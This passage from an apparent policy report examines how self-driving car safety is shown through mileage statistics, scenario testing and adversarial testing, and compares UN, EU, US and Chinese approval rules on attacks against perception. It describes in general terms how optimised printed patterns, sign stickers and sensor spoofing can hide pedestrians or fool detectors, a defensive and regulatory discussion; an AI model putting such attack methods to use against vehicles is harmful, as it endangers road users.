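A simpler idea is to drive until the record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far that would be. US drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true rate is F deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is

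(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−F·n).

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

n = −ln(0.05)/F = 3.0/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Injuries are much more common, at roughly 77 per 100 million miles in the same period, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower injury rate.

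Showing that a car is clearly better than human drivers takes more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement in the death rate (RAND) and 30 billion to show a 99.9% improvement (Mobileye). It criticises the models behind these estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND based its figure of 275 million miles on the binomial distribution, so the criticism does not apply to it. The criticism also matters little for the 5 billion miles, because a car 20% safer than human drivers would still be involved in about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to be a fair approximation.

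Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objected that developers already have some confidence in a car before it drives anywhere, because they have taken many precautions. The researcher argued that the useful calculation is how much test-driving adds to that confidence.

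For example, suppose that earlier evidence makes engineers 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and 10% sure that it is twice the human rate. Driving about 36 million miles without a death would raise their confidence in the lower rate to 95%. But the result depends heavily on the initial 90%, which has to come from something like a safety case.

Both calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's driverless cars had covered nearly 275 million miles by June 2026, but they used more than one generation of sensors and many versions of the software. An update that fixes one weakness can introduce another, which makes the miles driven before it weaker evidence that the updated car is safe.

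### Why mileage says little about an attacker

If nobody attacks a car during 275 million miles, its record contains no information about how it would handle an attack.

A few attacks during a road test would reveal little about how safe a car would be if attacks became common. Suppose someone attacks once in every 100 million miles. A test of 275 million miles would include about three attacks, and even if all of them succeeded, they would barely change the crash rate. But attacks, unlike fog, can become more common once people learn that a car handles them badly. If the method became public and attacks became a thousand times more common, the same car would face about 2,750 over the same distance.

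Failures under attack also spread differently from ordinary ones, because thousands of cars running the same software may all misread the same altered sign. Human drivers differ from one another, so a sign that confuses one may not confuse the next.

### What scenario tests and adversarial tests add

In scenario testing, engineers choose situations from the operational design domain and stage them on a track or in a simulator. This lets them study rare conditions with far fewer encounters. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 10,000 is crouching in dark clothing. A taxi would need about 3 million ordinary encounters to meet 300 such people, but a team with a test dummy can stage just those 300. If the taxi misses none, the team can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. At that rate, these pedestrians would add less than 1 in a million to the overall miss rate.

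The difficulty is choosing which scenarios to test. If a crossing has ten features that matter, such as clothing, walking speed and glare, and each can take ten values, there are 10 billion combinations. Engineers can test only a small sample and may leave out a feature that turns out to matter.

In adversarial testing, a team looks for the input that does the most harm within stated limits on cost, access and knowledge, rather than sampling conditions according to how often they occur. This can find weaknesses that random tests miss. If 1 printed pattern in 1,000 hides a pedestrian every time, a test of 30 randomly chosen patterns has a 3% chance of including one. A search that uses the detector's confidence scores to improve each pattern may find one quickly.

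A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often anyone will use it. Failure to find a successful attack is harder to interpret. If an attack fails in 30 independent trials, its true success rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence, but that limit applies only to the attack tested. Stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered the scores of defended image classifiers, and a car that passed could also fail against a stronger attack. The test is more convincing if an independent team designs new attacks, knows about the car's consistency checks, and is allowed to target several sensors together.

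### UN rules on cybersecurity and automated driving

Many countries outside North America use type approval, in which a government authority must approve a vehicle model before its manufacturer can sell it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes many of the detailed rules, including *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers cybersecurity. The approval authority, or a testing organisation it appoints, checks the manufacturer's risk assessment and then tests a vehicle to see whether the protective measures are in place. It tests a sample of the measures, concentrating on the highest risks. The manufacturer also needs a cybersecurity management certificate, which lasts at most three years.

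The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered every threat on the regulation's list. The list includes false satellite positioning messages, interference with sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. A manufacturer therefore has to consider a laser aimed at its lidar.

It is less clear whether it has to consider a sticker on a sign. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a sign has no such components. The entry on manipulated sensor information could cover a sticker if read broadly, but it is listed under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, and its example is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. The remedy for false messages also shows that the drafters had electronic messages in mind, because it requires the vehicle to verify that messages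 are authentic, which is possible for a radio message with a digital signature but not for a painted sign.

The UN's new rules on automated driving deal with safety more broadly. On 24 June 2026, the forum responsible for UN vehicle rules voted for two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use UN type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model that a wider group of countries can put into national law. The United States, China, Japan and Europe all voted in favour, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

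Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the member countries on 30 July, and it will not take effect if more than a fifth of them object within six months. The global technical regulation binds nobody directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give its reasons in writing if it cannot.

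Both texts require a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under Regulation 185, an approval authority judges the case, while under the global text another assessor may do so, depending on the country (Covington, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, Inside Global Tech, 2026). Manufacturers also need audited safety management throughout a system's life and must show that their simulators are credible (UN News, 2026).

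The new rules require cybersecurity in general terms. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026) describes them as consistent with Regulation 155, so the uncertainty about printed patterns probably applies to them too. The benchmark of a careful human driver may help to close this gap. A person would usually still recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so an assessor could reasonably ask why the car did not. However, the benchmark does not specify how many altered signs the assessor should try.

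### The European Union

The EU requires approval under Regulation 155 and set out its own rules for driverless vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). National approval authorities judge the evidence. Until 2026, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, according to draft text published by the Norwegian site Europalov. An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 lifted the limit for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Car parks are a cautious place to start because speeds there are low.

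The EU's AI Act of 2024 is unusually explicit about attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate, though it gives no threshold.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, so a carmaker does not have to show an approval authority that it meets the article. Vehicles remain under the existing approval laws, and the act requires the Commission to take the act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes future rules under those laws. Attacks on perception would become an explicit part of vehicle approval only if the Commission wrote them into those rules.

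### The United States

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover such things as brakes and crash protection. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it later finds a defect. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, so a company could put a driverless car on the road without showing NHTSA a safety case, if the car met the ordinary standards and state law allowed it.

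A company must apply to NHTSA for an exemption if it wants to sell vehicles that do not meet the ordinary standards, for example because they lack a steering wheel or brake pedal. In these cases, the agency judges the evidence in advance. Since June 2025, it has been willing to start with a limited permission and change the terms as the technology develops.

Otherwise NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports. Between June and December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance. From June 2025 to July 2026, the agency's follow-up contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. This system can correct a weakness after it has caused crashes, as the Tesla investigation may do, but it gives little warning of an attack that nobody has yet used. Even after an attack, the crash report might record only that a car missed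 a stop sign.

No federal standard requires manufacturers to consider attacks on perception, but NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance advises them to consider false satellite signals, jammed or spoofed lidar and radar, and altered road signs. The guidance is clearer about signs than Regulation 155 is.

On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would develop performance requirements for automated driving. The work is at an early stage. In *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the law firm Sidley doubts that the agency will finish during the current administration, although officials hope to. The agency has also withdrawn its January 2025 proposal for the *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program*, under which companies could have volunteered for federal evaluation and oversight.

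### China

Manufacturers in China need approval from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which relies on tests by designated laboratories. A mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new models since January 2026. Like Regulation 155, it requires a system for managing cybersecurity risks. Its technical requirements focus on external connections, communications, software updates and data, so they are poorly suited to attacks that use a printed pattern, which reaches the car only through its camera.

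China is also adapting the UN's work on automated driving. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its representative described a national regulation based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These would leave less to an assessor's judgement, but they would help against attacks only if some of them dealt with attacks.

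| Rules | Who judges the evidence | Must manufacturers consider attacks on perception? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Approval authority or its testing organisation | Yes for sensor interference and false satellite signals; unclear for printed patterns |
| UN rules on automated driving | Approval authority, or an assessor chosen under national law | Cybersecurity in general terms; Regulation 185 not yet in force |
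| EU vehicle approval | National approval authority | Yes, through Regulation 155 |
| EU AI Act | Nobody directly, for vehicles | Names adversarial examples, but affects cars only through future vehicle rules |
| United States | The manufacturer, with NHTSA investigating afterwards | No, but voluntary guidance recommends it |
| China | The ministry, using designated laboratories | Cybersecurity is mandatory, with the emphasis on connections and data |

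### Fixed tests or safety cases?

Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants fixed tests of how automated vehicles behave. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), he says that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". US law already requires federal vehicle standards to be practicable and stated in objective terms. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, which they could hardly do if the meaning of a standard depended on an assessor's opinion.

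The US standard for automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA completed in 2024, includes a test for pedestrians. A car drives towards a mannequin by day and in the dark. It passes if it stops without touching the mannequin, and a collision is a failure whatever the manufacturer argues. Anyone with the equipment can repeat the test and compare one car with another. Sidley reports that NHTSA plans to change the standard's testing requirements and its first compliance date, so even a simple test can take years to settle.

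A car can pass every test on a list and still fail in a situation that is not on it. Manufacturers also know the tests in advance and may tune their detectors to the test mannequin. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the writing of UL 4600, is a prominent advocate of safety cases, which require a company to explain why its evidence covers the whole operational design domain. The UN rules follow this approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that wrote them, said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. OICA, the international association of carmakers, welcomed the rules.

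The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod aircraft, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious dangers. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. She recommends that they try to show that it is unsafe instead, as adversarial testing does.

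The two approaches can work together. Fixed tests can set a minimum that manufacturers must meet whatever their safety case, and the safety case can cover what the tests leave out. The UN rules already call for evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The choice matters more for attacks, because a published attack test would lose much of its value once manufacturers trained their detectors on its printed patterns.

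A better test would fix the attacker's budget, access and time, and let an independent team design new attacks for each car. An assessor reviewing a safety case could ask for such a test, but it would be much harder to write into a US standard. According to NHTSA, the test procedures must let manufacturers make sure their vehicles comply, and no manufacturer can be sure of resisting an attack that nobody has designed yet.
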